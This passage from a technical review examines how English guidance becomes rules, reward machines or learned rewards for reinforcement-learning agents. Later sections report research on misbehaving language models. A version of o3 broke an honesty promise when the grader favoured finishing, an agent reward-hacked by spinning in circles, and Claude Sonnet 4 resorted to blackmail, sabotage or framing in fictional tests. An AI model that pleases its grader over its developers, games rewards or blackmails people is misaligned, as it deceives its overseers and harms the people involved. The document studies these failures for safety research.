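The agent therefore starts with an estimate of which situations are promising but no preference among actions. By Wiewiora's result, starting this way would be equivalent to adding a potential-based bonus with V as the potential, for an agent with a table of Q-values. Bad advice can make the wrong situations look promising, but it doesn't directly teach the agent to prefer the wrong actions.

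| Skill replaced with random actions | Return of the program alone | Return of the learning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up the key | About 0.88 | About 0.9 within 500,000 steps |
| Opening the door | About 0.88 | About 0.9 within 500,000 steps |
| Walking to the door | About 0.56 | Similar, after a short delay |
| Walking to the box | About 0.2 | Similar, but only near the end of training |

An agent without advice had a return near zero throughout. With two skills damaged, most agents still reached a high return, and the worst combination levelled off at about 0.6. Agents that copied the damaged programs' actions more directly did worse. They began well, then collapsed to almost nothing. With one skill damaged, they had recovered only to between 0.4 and 0.7 after two million steps.

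These results are decent evidence that advice can be far from expert quality and still be useful, but they probably understate the harm from real mistakes. An agent that acts at random next to a door will eventually open it, while one that keeps trying a locked door without a key never will. Random actions are therefore a mild substitute for the loops and repeated back-and-forth movements that Kadkol and Wong saw in programs written by language models.

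### Reward machines from a prompt

Mistakes in a reward machine written by a language model can change what counts as success, so a comparison with expert-written machines would be especially valuable. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o an English description of a task and a picture of the environment. GPT-4o wrote the reward machine, Python code to detect each event, and a short English instruction for each state. A second model criticised the draft over several rounds, and a person could approve the result or ask for changes.

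In three long MiniGrid tasks, including BlockedUnlockPickup, agents with these machines earned nearly the maximum reward. An ordinary DQN, a DQN with a curiosity bonus and a language model that chose actions directly all failed. In a world based on Minecraft, an agent with a machine learned to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond, while the same agent without one made little progress.

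None of the main experiments includes an expert-written machine. The baselines show that the tasks are very hard without intermediate rewards, but an expert's machine would also supply those rewards. Creus Castanver and colleagues prove that their rewards preserve the best policy of the original task, but the guarantee is for well-designed machines, and whether GPT-4o designs them well needs to be tested.

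The English instructions in these machines help the agent reuse what it has learned, and an expert's machine usually lacks them. The agent receives a numerical summary of the current instruction, and similar instructions, such as "pick up a blue key" and "pick up a red key", have similar summaries, so it can apply what it learned for one to the other. In one demonstration, an agent trained on two tasks completed a third without further training, because the third combined familiar steps. This advantage comes from the English, so an expert could also gain it by adding such instructions to a hand-written machine.

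Parac and Ardon (2026) point out in *RM-VLM* that ARM-FM bases the code that detects events on the environment's source code. That works for a game, but a robot in a kitchen has no such source code. In their own system, a language model writes the machine, and a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, determines which conditions hold in each picture.

Since the vision model makes mistakes, the program keeps a probability for each state of the machine instead of committing to one. Suppose the machine moves from "no key" to "has key" when the agent picks up a key. Before looking at the picture, the program gives this a 10% chance. The vision model reports a key in 90% of pictures where the agent has one and in 5% where it doesn't. After one report of a key,

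P(has key) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.67

If the agent always keeps the key after getting it, a second report raises the probability to 0.98. A single false report therefore does less damage than in an ordinary reward machine, which would move to the next state immediately.

RM-VLM succeeded more often than other methods that take rewards from vision models in all three test environments: a grid world, a robot arm and a 3D world where the agent collects objects. Those methods didn't use hand-written rewards either, so the result doesn't show how RM-VLM compares with rewards written by an expert. RM-VLM also still needs some human knowledge, because someone has to describe the environment's physical constraints in English and the program needs some correct labels to estimate how often the vision model is wrong.

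### Letting the model narrow a search

A language model can also help without writing any rules. In *inductive logic programming*, programs learn logic rules from examples. They need limits on which rules to consider, called a *language bias*. NLRL's templates and NUDGE's list of predicates are both language biases written by people.

The limits matter because the number of possible rules grows quickly with the number of conditions. If a rule can have at most three conditions, 20 possible conditions give 1,350 combinations and 40 give 10,700. An expert who leaves out irrelevant conditions therefore greatly reduces the program's search. GPT-4o did a similar job in BlendRL by choosing the predicates, but the English instructions then determined how to combine them.

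If the language model lists an unnecessary condition, the search for rules takes longer, but if it omits a necessary one, the search may be unable to find the right rule. A cautious user would therefore ask for a generous list and let the search discard the unnecessary conditions. This also avoids relying on the model to combine conditions correctly, since GPT-4o was much worse at combining them than at identifying them in the spacecraft requirements. But the search needs examples or rewards to choose between rules, so it will find rules for punching monkeys if the reward favors that.

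### What each source is good for

The usual argument for expert-written rules is that they are more precise. GRAIL supports this, since the experts' measurements for "left of a ladder" worked far better than the language models'. Claude's program for Unlock was imprecise in another way, because its code did not fully match its comment. However, an expert's rule can be precise and still state the wrong requirement.

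Accountability is another reason to keep an expert. If a rule causes harm, someone has to be able to explain why it is there and who approved it. The confusion over BlendRL's valuation functions shows how easily this information can get lost, even in published papers by largely the same people. A record of the prompts, the model's output and every later edit would solve much of the problem, whoever wrote the rules.

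Experts might also foresee more rare cases, but none of these experiments tests whether they do. Correcting a program after watching it run only fixes failures that somebody sees. If the agent in Unlock reached the door without the key in 5% of layouts, there would be a 36% chance of watching 20 episodes without seeing it happen. An expert who reads the code might notice the missing check.

The main argument for using English is that it requires less work from experts. To compare language models of different sizes, Creus Castanver and colleagues had them write reward machines for 1,000 different tasks. At half an hour per machine, an expert would have needed 500 hours. Larger models wrote correct machines much more reliably, although another language model judged their correctness. The approach also worked in grid worlds, a 3D world and robot simulations. Writing the rules by hand would have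 required people who knew each environment well.

English is also easier to revise, as Kadkol and Wong's corrections show. But *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of agents that learn from language, traces many failures to poor grounding and warns that more detailed instructions do not necessarily improve grounding. If the code for on_ladder accepts a player 40 pixels away, rewording "when on a ladder" won't fix the rule unless it leads somebody to change the code.

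For now, the most defensible arrangement is probably for an expert to define and test the conditions for an environment, and for other people to write the rules in English. Later instructions can then reuse those conditions, and the language model combines familiar conditions as a clear sentence describes, which is the part of the task it has handled best.

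## How do they compare with a reward function learned from people?

Whether an expert or a language model writes the rules, somebody has to know what the agent should do in each situation. People can often judge a performance without knowing that. Someone who couldn't explain how to play Kangaroo could still watch two clips and pick the better one. A program can fit a reward function to many such choices, and the agent then trains on that reward instead of the game's points. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, and AI companies use it to train chatbots.

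A reward function learned from people's choices is appealing for Kangaroo because, if those people prefer rescues, it should reward rescues. Rules drawn from English have to counteract the game's score, which gives points for punching monkeys.

### From choices to numbers

The usual formula comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Each clip gets a total R, the sum of the rewards for everything that happens in it. People choose the clip with the higher total more often, though not every time:

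P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = σ(R(A) − R(B))

Here σ is the S-shaped curve that BlendRL's valuation functions use. If the totals are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of 1 raises it to 73%, and a lead of 2 to 88%.

The program looks for the rewards that make people's choices most probable. Suppose the reward depends on only two numbers, f for each floor climbed and p for each monkey punched. Ten people compare a clip of the mother climbing one floor with a clip of her punching one monkey, and eight prefer the climb. The formula gives 80% when f − p = ln(8/2) = 1.39. The same people then split evenly between one floor and three punches, so f = 3p. Solving the two equations gives p = 0.69 and f = 2.08.

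The fitted reward also predicts which clips people will prefer when nobody has compared them. Two floors are worth 4.16 and five punches 3.47, so it predicts that about 67% of people would prefer the two floors. If all ten people had preferred the climb in the first comparison, the best fit would have made the gap between f and p infinite. Programs usually penalise very large rewards to prevent this.

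*Inverse reinforcement learning* learns a reward function from demonstrations. In a common version, the probability that a person plays a particular sequence of moves is proportional to exp(R), where R is the sequence's total reward. This extends the Bradley–Terry formula from two options to every possible sequence, so the program looks for a reward function that makes the demonstrated play likely compared with everything else the person could have done.

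### Two rewards that fit every choice

Suppose all the clips come from the ordinary game, where the joey is on the top floor. One candidate reward function adds 1 for each floor the mother climbs and subtracts 1 for each floor she descends. Another adds 1 for each floor she gets closer to the joey and subtracts 1 for each floor she gets further away.

| What happens in the clip | Height reward | Joey reward |
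|---|---|---|
| Joey at the top, mother climbs two floors | 2 | 2 |
| Joey at the top, mother stays where she is | 0 | 0 |
| Joey at the top, mother goes down one floor | −1 | −1 |
| Joey at the bottom, mother climbs one floor | 1 | −1 |
| Joey at the bottom, mother goes down one floor | −1 | 1 |

The two reward functions give every clip from the ordinary game the same total, so thousands more comparisons from that game would not distinguish between them. Demonstrations would not help either, since a good player always climbs. But on a new level with the joey at the bottom, an agent trained on the height reward would climb away from her.

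The English rule "If the joey is below you, go down" can help distinguish between the two reward functions. A program can treat it as one more choice, in which the person prefers going down to going up on the new level. That choice has a probability of σ(2) = 0.88 under the joey reward and σ(−2) = 0.12 under the height reward. If the two functions were equally likely beforehand, the joey reward is now 7.4 times as likely as the height reward. Comparing two clips from the new level would have worked just as well, but somebody would have had to build the level first, whereas a person only has to imagine the level to write the rule.

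Now suppose the person offers BlendRL's rule for climbing, "go up when on a ladder". This is good advice throughout the ordinary game. Applied to the new level, it makes the height reward 7.4 times as likely, so the program selects the wrong function. Without the rule, it would not have favored one function over another. If the program counts the rule as a separate choice in each of ten new situations, the odds rise to about 485 million to one. Those odds are far too high, because all ten choices come from one sentence by a person who was probably thinking only of the ordinary game.

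### Instructions and descriptions

A better program would consider which situations the speaker had in mind. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) worked out how to do this for a simple mushroom-picking task. There are nine kinds of mushroom, combining three colours with three textures, and each colour or texture adds between −2 and 2 points. A guide who knows these values gives one piece of advice to a tourist who doesn't.

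The guide can give an *instruction*, such as "take the spotted red one", or a *description*, such as "blue is worth −2". An instruction is a partial policy, like an action rule. If that mushroom isn't there, a tourist who follows the instruction literally has to pick at random. A description gives part of the reward function, so it can help wherever that colour or texture appears.

The better choice depends on the *horizon* H, the number of patches the tourist will visit with this advice. The guide can see the first patch but not the later ones. The average value of the advice per patch is

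U = (1/H) · U_present + (1 − 1/H) · U_future

Suppose an instruction is worth 2 points in the first patch and an average of 0.3 in each later one, while a description is worth 1 point in every patch. The instruction averages 2 points per patch over one patch, 1.15 over two and 0.87 over three, so the description is better once there are three patches. Sumers and colleagues use the horizon, here the number of patches, as a measure of autonomy. A short horizon means that someone supervises the agent closely, and a long one means that it has to manage alone.

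In their simulations, instructions worked better at short horizons and descriptions at longer ones. With a long enough horizon, the ideal guide described the value of green even when the first patch had no green mushrooms, because green mattered most overall.

People behaved in much the same way. Sumers and colleagues analysed 2,772 pieces of advice from 99 participants, who each advised 28 tourists visiting one, two or four patches. Participants mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to those visiting more, and 96 of the 99 used both. They chose their advice from menus, which made it easier to analyse but less like ordinary speech.

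A guide who chooses to give an instruction is probably thinking about the patch in view, so a listener should be careful about applying it elsewhere. Sumers and colleagues built a listener that estimates the reward function together with the guide's horizon, meaning how far ahead the guide is thinking. Its average reward in later patches was 0.94, compared with 0.79 for a listener that took the advice literally. When agents then learned from their own choices, those without advice had a regret of 12.14 points after 25 choices. Taking advice literally reduced this to 10.23, and estimating the horizon reduced it to 9.55.

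On the new Kangaroo level, a listener of this kind might treat "go up when on a ladder" as advice about the levels the speaker knew, and remain uncertain about the joey at the bottom. BlendRL applies the rule wherever its conditions hold, without inferring which levels it was meant for.

The mushroom result suggests that rules suit agents that people watch closely or games that stay much the same, while an agent that will face new levels alone needs to know what the person values. However, picking a mushroom takes one step, whereas reaching the joey requires climbing ladders to the top floor. An agent told only that "the joey is what matters" learns nothing about ladders and may take a very long time to find the top floor by chance. Rules about ladders also apply to every ladder, so they should remain useful for longer than instructions like "take the spotted red one" did in the experiment.

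### Comments in place of choices

A choice between two clips contains at most one bit of information, so four choices can distinguish at most 16 possible reward functions. With a single comment, however, a person can point to the exact moment something went wrong. In *From Words To Rewards*, Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026) used GPT-4o to turn comments into labels for training a reward function.

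In the main experiment, 26 people watched an agent move through a grid with furniture in it. Only the people could see the path the agent was supposed to follow. After each ten-step attempt, a person wrote a comment such as "Go above the clock", and GPT-4o converted it into good or bad labels for particular squares. The agent estimated the probability that each square was on the path, starting at 0.5. One good label raised this to 0.75, and one bad label lowered it to 0.25. The agent then took the route whose squares had the highest total probability and received another comment.

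| Feedback, four rounds | Runs that ended with exactly the right path |
|---|---|
| Choices between two attempts | 0% |
| Overall tone of a comment | 0% |
| Comments, no guidelines | 0% |
| Comments, with guidelines | 25.5% |
| True score for the whole attempt | 0% |
| True label for each square visited | 25.0% |

With guidelines, one comment reduced the agent's error by 42%, more than the true labels did. The true labels covered only squares the agent had visited, while a comment could direct it to new ones. After four comments, the error was about a third of its original size.

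The guidelines raised the result from 0% to 25.5%. Without them, people wrote things like "follow the gray path until you reach the star", which is useless to an agent that can't see the path or the star. The guidelines were to describe good and bad places relative to the furniture or to steps in the attempt, and to avoid directions such as "go up" and "turn right", because the system was learning the value of places, not of actions. BlendRL's instructions consist almost entirely of such directions. Both methods accept ordinary English in principle, but each works best with a particular kind of sentence, and people don't write that kind without help. Even with the guidelines, only 70.6% of the labels were correct, compared with 63.7% for labels derived from choices.

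Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also tested comments on a simulated robot arm and a Rubik's Cube. Ten comments raised the arm's reward by 40%, while ten choices left it much lower. On the cube, where the goal was an orange X on the front face, ten comments were enough to produce the X, but ten choices brought no meaningful improvement. An agent trained on a hand-written reward for each correct square got stuck with three of the X's five squares orange, whereas a person could write that the top right corner should be orange. Each environment still needed its own hand-designed prompt, so this method also requires an expert.

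### Using language to narrow the candidates

Comments and demonstrations can also correct each other. *Masked IRL* (2025) describes a method for robots in which a language model reads an instruction and marks which parts of the state matter. Training then penalises the reward function for changing when only the irrelevant parts change. Given the instruction "get to the joey, wherever she is" in Kangaroo, the language model could mark the distance to the joey as relevant and the mother's height as irrelevant, which would rule out the height reward. Deleting the opponent from the Pong agent's list of objects had a similar effect, but a person had to edit the list. When an instruction is vague, the language model in *Masked IRL* uses the demonstrations to clarify it.

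The language model can still misjudge which features are relevant. If it read "climb to the joey" and marked height as relevant and the joey's position as irrelevant, the program would discard the correct reward function, and every demonstration from the ordinary game would fit the wrong one.

Such a mistake would be easier to notice if a person could read the reward function. Most learned reward functions are neural networks, which nobody can check line by line. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) instead uses language models to search for code for a reward function that explains an expert's demonstrations. The paper reports that, on simulated robots, grid worlds and Android phone tasks, agents trained on these rewards performed well compared with agents that imitated the demonstrations or trained on the true rewards. A person who saw that the code included the mother's height but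 not the joey could correct it before training another agent.

### Trade-offs, order and new situations

| | Rules drawn from English | Reward fitted to people's judgements |
|---|---|---|
| What people have to do | Work out what to do in each situation and say it in a few sentences | Recognise better play, usually many times |
| Trade-offs between goals | Only roughly, through rule weights | Directly, as in "one floor is worth three punches" |
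| Conditions and order | Conditions directly, and order if something records past events | Only if the reward function's input includes them |
| How errors show themselves | In the rule's text, in its code or in play | Mostly in play, after training |
| Reading and editing | Easy for the rule, harder for the valuation functions | Hard for a neural network, easier for code |
| New situations | The same advice wherever the conditions hold, and none elsewhere | A number for every situation, reliable or not |

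The main strength of a fitted reward is that it handles trade-offs, but it can get them wrong in ways the comparisons don't reveal. In the earlier example, a floor was worth 2.08 and a punch 0.69. If the mother can punch four monkeys in the time it takes to climb one floor, fighting earns 2.77 and climbing earns 2.08, so the agent will stay and fight. The people preferred a floor to a punch, but nobody asked them to compare a floor with four punches. Someone who thinks a rescue matters more than any number of punches can't express that with a finite ratio. A rule such as "never punch unless a monkey blocks the way" can come close, if the designer enforces it as a mask.

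Comparisons may work better than language when a person wants the mother to weigh safety against speed. "Be careful near monkeys, but don't waste time" gives a language model little to turn into conditions, while a few dozen comparisons between cautious and reckless clips could show how much delay is acceptable.

A reward function that worked well in every test can also fail in new situations. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), a program searched for settings of a reward based on an agent's internal "needs", keeping the settings that best served the designer's goal. The researchers then added an action that reset the needs for free. Agents trained on this reward did worse than agents trained on the task's own reward alone. The reward came from a search, not from human choices, but rewards learned from people can probably fail in the same way, because neither method can test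 a reward against a shortcut missing from its data.

### Learning to please the grader

The reward function "whatever the grader approves of" also fits all the comparisons people make. The *grader* is the person or program that scores the agent. One clip from a new level can separate the height reward from the joey reward, but a new clip can't rule out the approval reward, because the grader scores that clip too.

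To learn this, an agent needs some representation of its grader, which language models can have. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it has learned about the grader's preferences. If the grader and the developers want the same thing, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that does what its developers intend, so the researchers had to create a conflict between the grader's preferences and the developers' intentions.

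The researchers trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader favoured one way of writing a piece of Python code and users favoured another. The other set reversed these preferences. If both copies followed the grader's preference, the model was reward-seeking. The researchers used documents because a model might suspect a test if the prompt stated the preference. They included users as a second party because, in early trials with only one party, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. They checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it identified the right party each time on short Python tasks.

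They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish the job.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader favours finishing | Broke the promise: grader favours honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
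| Later | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The last column compares the odds of breaking the promise in the two conditions on a logarithmic scale, calculated from the percentages. Across 14 coding evaluations, o3 also sided with the grader more as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied. The earlier version's results are harder to interpret because both sets of documents made it break the promise much less often. Højmark and colleagues suspect that having so many documents about honesty made honesty more prominent in general.

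The effect is not universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula that helps explain why training might spread such a habit. If a behaviour appears in a fraction q of the model's attempts, and those attempts score better than average by Ā, then each round of training changes the behaviour's weight, on a logarithmic scale, by

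change = c · q · Ā

where c is a constant of the training method. A habit that appears in 1% of attempts with an advantage of 2 grows by 0.02c, while one that appears in 30% with an advantage of 0.1 grows by 0.03c. So a common habit with a slight advantage can spread faster than a rare one with a large advantage.

Training on many different tasks may favour reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* explores this with a simplified mathematical model. Training reinforces a trick only in the environments where it works, but asking "what will the grader reward?" can help in all of them, so success in one environment strengthens the habit in the others. The model assumes that the habit transfers at least as well as ordinary skills and gives some advantage on average, and its author warns against taking the details too seriously. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der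 Weij and colleagues develop a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and report testing it on several training pipelines and models.

### Do trained rules escape this problem?

A BlendRL agent in Kangaroo almost certainly can't be reward-seeking in this sense, because its rules have no predicate for a grader and its neural network takes only the game as input. But it can still learn to earn reward in ways nobody intended. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) calls this *reward hacking* and distinguishes it from reward-seeking. Meinke's example is a well-known game-playing agent that spun its boat in circles to collect reward without having any concept of reward. A Kangaroo agent that stays downstairs to punch monkeys is doing much the same thing.

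Rules don't prevent this if training adjusts their weights to raise the same reward. The growth formula is for a different training method from BlendRL's, but it shows roughly what happens. Suppose a rule makes the mother climb in 40% of attempts instead of 1%. Climbing then initially grows 40 times as fast if it earns more than average, or shrinks 40 times as fast if it earns less. The rule determines how common climbing is at the start, but the reward determines whether it becomes more or less common. This would fit the gap between points and rescues in GRAIL's results.

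Designers can fix the weights and the rules' share of control so that the reward can't reduce either, but they then lose the protection that training provides against bad rules. Or they can train the weights on a reward fitted to people's choices. The rules would help the agent find the joey, and the fitted reward would reward the agent for going there, but any mistake in the fitted reward would affect the weights as well.

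Reward-seeking is more likely to appear in the language model that writes the rules. If training has taught that model to favour whatever a grader scores highly, and it has information that the game's points will be used to judge its rules, it might write rules for punching monkeys when the person asked for a rescue. Højmark and colleagues' method could test for this, using one set of documents in which the grader rewards points and another in which it rewards following the instructions. A person could also catch this failure by reading the rules, since "punch if a monkey is close" is not a translation of "rescue the joey". A slightly wrong distance in a valuation function would be much harder to spot.

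## Do the words need to become logic at all?

Much of the trouble with language-derived rules comes from turning English into predicates and code that most users can't check. A language model could instead read the guidance and act on it, or help another program do so. Nobody would have to write "on a ladder" as a formula, and the guidance could use "not", "unless" and everything else that English allows. But the model would have to interpret the words again in each new situation, and there would be no code showing people how it interpreted them.

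### English and programs compared

An early experiment suggests that the choice between English and a formal language can matter less than the concepts people express. In *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) wanted an agent to share people's expectations about simple patterns. To find out what people expect, they showed participants a 4 × 4 grid of red and white tiles with one tile covered, and asked what colour the covered tile should be if a very simple rule had produced the pattern. Each participant's completed grid went to the next participant with a different tile covered. The researchers kept the 500 most common patterns, then used a neural network to generate a control set with similar statistics.

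In the game built from these patterns, a player uncovers tiles one at a time, trying to find all the red ones while uncovering as few white ones as possible. People did better on the patterns that came from people than on the control patterns. An agent that learned only from reward did the opposite, even though it had trained on the patterns from people.

Kumar and colleagues then gave the agent an extra job during training, which was to predict a numerical summary of a description of the hidden pattern. They added the prediction error to PPO's usual loss:

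total loss = PPO loss + c · (predicted summary − true summary)²

| What the description consisted of | Where the agent then did better |
|---|---|
| English sentences written by people | People's patterns |
| English from a template, listing the row and column of each red tile | Control patterns |
| Programs made of basic drawing commands, such as "move" and "left" | No significant difference |
| Programs that could also reuse longer routines from earlier programs | People's patterns |

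One kind of English description worked and another didn't, and the same was true of programs. The kinds that worked contained abstractions, such as a person's phrase "U shape" or a program's call to a routine that draws one. With people's sentences, the agent also became worse at the control patterns than it had been without any descriptions, so the sentences changed its bias and did not only give it more information.

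The grids were tiny, and the sentences described patterns instead of recommending actions. Still, the result suggests a possible weakness in BlendRL's vocabulary. Predicates such as left_of and closeby are more like basic drawing commands than "U shape", so translating guidance into them may lose ideas such as "trapped" or "a clear run to the ladder". Logic can express both ideas, but only if somebody defines a predicate for each.

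### Rules that stay in English

Srivastava, Colas and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck*, kept the rules in English and had a language model apply them. After the agent has played for a while, the model Llama 2 compares its best and worst games and writes a rule that might explain the difference, such as "If I observe Blue, move NORTH." In each state, the program gives Llama 2 the rule and a description of the state, and reads off how likely the model is to name each action. These probabilities form a policy, π_L. A Q-learning agent then updates its estimates as if its next action will be the one with the highest value of

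Q(s, a) + λ · ln π_L(a|s)

Suppose Llama 2 gives north a probability of 97% and each of the other three directions 1%. The logarithms differ by 4.6, so if λ is 0.1, another direction needs a Q-value at least 0.46 higher to be chosen. As an action's probability approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, and the rule acts almost like a mask. Llama 2 does in one step what BlendRL does with predicates, valuation functions and action rules, so there are no intermediate steps for a person to inspect.

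One test resembles the problem with Pong, where several policies earn the same reward. A speaker can see which two of five balls are blue, but can only send numbers to a listener, who has to pick the blue balls. Any one-to-one code works equally well. Ordinary Q-learning agents settled on arbitrary codes, while agents with rules from Llama 2 settled on the obvious one, in which 1 means ball 1. Agents with a human-written sentence telling the listener to select the same number as its partner also settled on the obvious code. When the researchers made the speaker use a scrambled code, agents with this sentence learned more slowly than agents with no rule, especially when λ was high, but they eventually adapted. Llama 2 could revise its rules, and agents that used them adapted faster.

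In another test, the agent had to cross a 7 × 7 maze in which some cells were red or blue. The best move from a red cell was south, and from a blue cell it was north and then east. The rules did not speed up learning in the first maze, but they helped in a new maze with the same colours. Llama 2 also chose every move by itself in a separate trial, using the best rules from the end of training, and never reached the goal within the time limit. A much stronger model would probably explore better, but no model could work out where the walls are from a rule about colours.

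The rules also helped people. Students who read one solved a new maze in fewer steps than students who saw a map of the best moves for an earlier maze.

In *Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning*, Tec, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had the agent learn which English rule to follow. In one task, the agent decides when to issue heat warnings, with a limited number available each season. A language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a description of the day and writes five candidate rules, such as issuing a warning when the heat index is above 105 °F if at least three warnings remain. A small neural network, which learns from reward, picks one of the five. The language model then chooses the action that follows from the rule and writes an explanation.

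After 2,000 training steps, this agent did better than both PPO and the same language model reasoning freely. With 50 times as many steps, PPO overtook the agent in two tasks about sharing medical monitors among new mothers, but not in the heat task. The 40 people surveyed mostly preferred the agent's explanations to those of the freely reasoning model.

These rules are easy to read but less informative than they look. The model makes up numbers like 105 on the spot, and it writes new rules at every step, so a reader can't predict the agent's next action from its current rule. A BlendRL rule stays the same for the whole game. Tec and colleagues also had the language model judge whether each rule was compatible with the action taken. The answer was always yes, which they saw as a sign that this way of checking explanations has limits.

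A language model can also read the manual and play directly. *TextAtari* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) turned the states of 23 Atari games into sentences and had three language models choose the actions. In one version, the prompt included a short summary of the game's manual, covering the controls, the scoring and how the game ends. In another, it included a record of good play by a trained agent. These two additions helped most reliably, and together they raised scores by more than 100% on average, though this figure doesn't show how much the manuals contributed. The models still stayed below 10% of human performance in over 90% of cases.

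Those models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and today's best would surely play far better. The computation needed to read the prompt is a more lasting problem. Some games used 40,000 to 50,000 tokens (pieces of words) for a single decision, and some took over 300 hours per model, whereas BlendRL's rules need only a little arithmetic for each decision. The program also discarded the oldest background messages when a prompt neared the length limit, so guidance in a prompt, unlike a compiled rule, can disappear in the middle of a long game.

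### Text that shapes training

A developer can avoid long prompts by training the model on the guidance. Anthropic does this with *Claude's Constitution*, a long statement of how its Claude models should act and why. The company says in it that the text directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but warns that the behaviour may not always match it.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested which kinds of text work best. They put an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, into fictional situations where it could reach a goal by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing somebody for a crime. The table shows how often it did any of these after different kinds of extra training.

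| Extra training text | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar situations in which the model resists the temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations in which it also discusses its values | 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

Examples of good behaviour alone helped little, even though they closely resembled the test. Adding the reasons for the behaviour helped much more. The advice to people was the most efficient text, but only because Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%.

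An action rule cannot include reasons like these. "Go up when on a ladder" gives the condition for climbing but not the reason, which is that the joey is at the top. A model given that reason could infer that it should go down when the joey is at the bottom.

Training on text can also fail in a way that is hard to notice. The examples that resembled the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in separate audits. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such examples, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

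Broader texts generalised better. In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The researchers expect more text to lower the rate further, but warn that a model may memorise the constitution without adopting it. Nobody can find a clause of the constitution inside Claude and check whether it is working, whereas a person can delete a bad rule from BlendRL.

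### Where instructions run out

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company argued that models are taking more consequential actions and therefore need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The new version has five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also retired much of the detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

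The argument is good when an agent will meet new situations. No list of rules about ladders covers every level a game designer might invent, and a longer list would give a language model more chances to mistranslate a rule.

On the other hand, judgement is hard to check. If the rule is "never punch unless a monkey blocks the way", a program can go through a recorded game and list every violation, and anyone who defines "blocks" the same way will get the same list. There is no such test for "care". When a model doesn't follow an instruction literally, an observer may not be able to tell whether it understood the purpose, made a mistake or was seeking reward.

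Examples can make a value more precise, but only if they are hard enough that reasonable readings of the value give different answers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

OpenAI still keeps some fixed rules in the Spec, as firm safety boundaries. *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI has acknowledged its current models don't fully follow the new version and is exploring new training methods. Until those methods work, a developer who needs a boundary to hold has a reason to enforce it outside the model.

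### Rules that change a model's answer

Putting a rule in the prompt may not be enough, at least for small models. *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that predict what happens next in an environment, such as which page a shopping site will show after a click. Its system, NeSyS, applies rules to the model's answer instead of putting them in the prompt.

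The language model first gives each possible outcome a probability p. Each rule is a Python function that scores the outcome, normally from −1 to 1, or gives 0 if the rule doesn't apply. The program adds up the scores, multiplied by the rules' weights, to get a total E. It then picks the outcome with the highest value of

p · exp(γE), where γ = 1 + ln(highest p / lowest p)

Suppose the model gives the wrong outcome a probability of 0.90 and the right one 0.10, which makes γ 1 + ln 9, or about 3.2. If one rule with a weight of 1 scores the wrong outcome −1 and no rule applies to the right one, the wrong outcome drops to 0.04 and the right one stays at 0.10. Because γ grows with the gap between the probabilities, a full penalty from one such rule is always enough to reverse the model's ranking, unless other rules offset it. Zhao and colleagues call this a soft penalty, but it works much like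 a mask, and accuracy hardly changed when they tried a real mask.

The table compares NeSyS with an earlier method, WALL-E, which puts learned rules in the prompt in English. It shows the accuracy of two small models on multiple-choice questions after training on part of the data.

| | School science tasks | Shopping site | Minecraft crafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), no rules | 61.7% | 45.9% | 75.4% |
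| Llama 3.2, rules in the prompt | 59.5% | 46.1% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3.2, rules as scores | 68.3% | 92.2% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3 (4 billion parameters), no rules | 68.5% | 46.1% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3, rules in the prompt | 68.1% | 46.2% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3, rules as scores | 71.0% | 92.6% | 88.4% |

Putting the rules in the prompt made almost no difference, but the same models improved in every environment when the rules were used as scores. Zhao and colleagues think that small or heavily trained models tend to ignore rules in the prompt. Llama's results on the science tasks fit this explanation, since prompt rules had raised its accuracy from 32.3% to 38.3% before the extra training.

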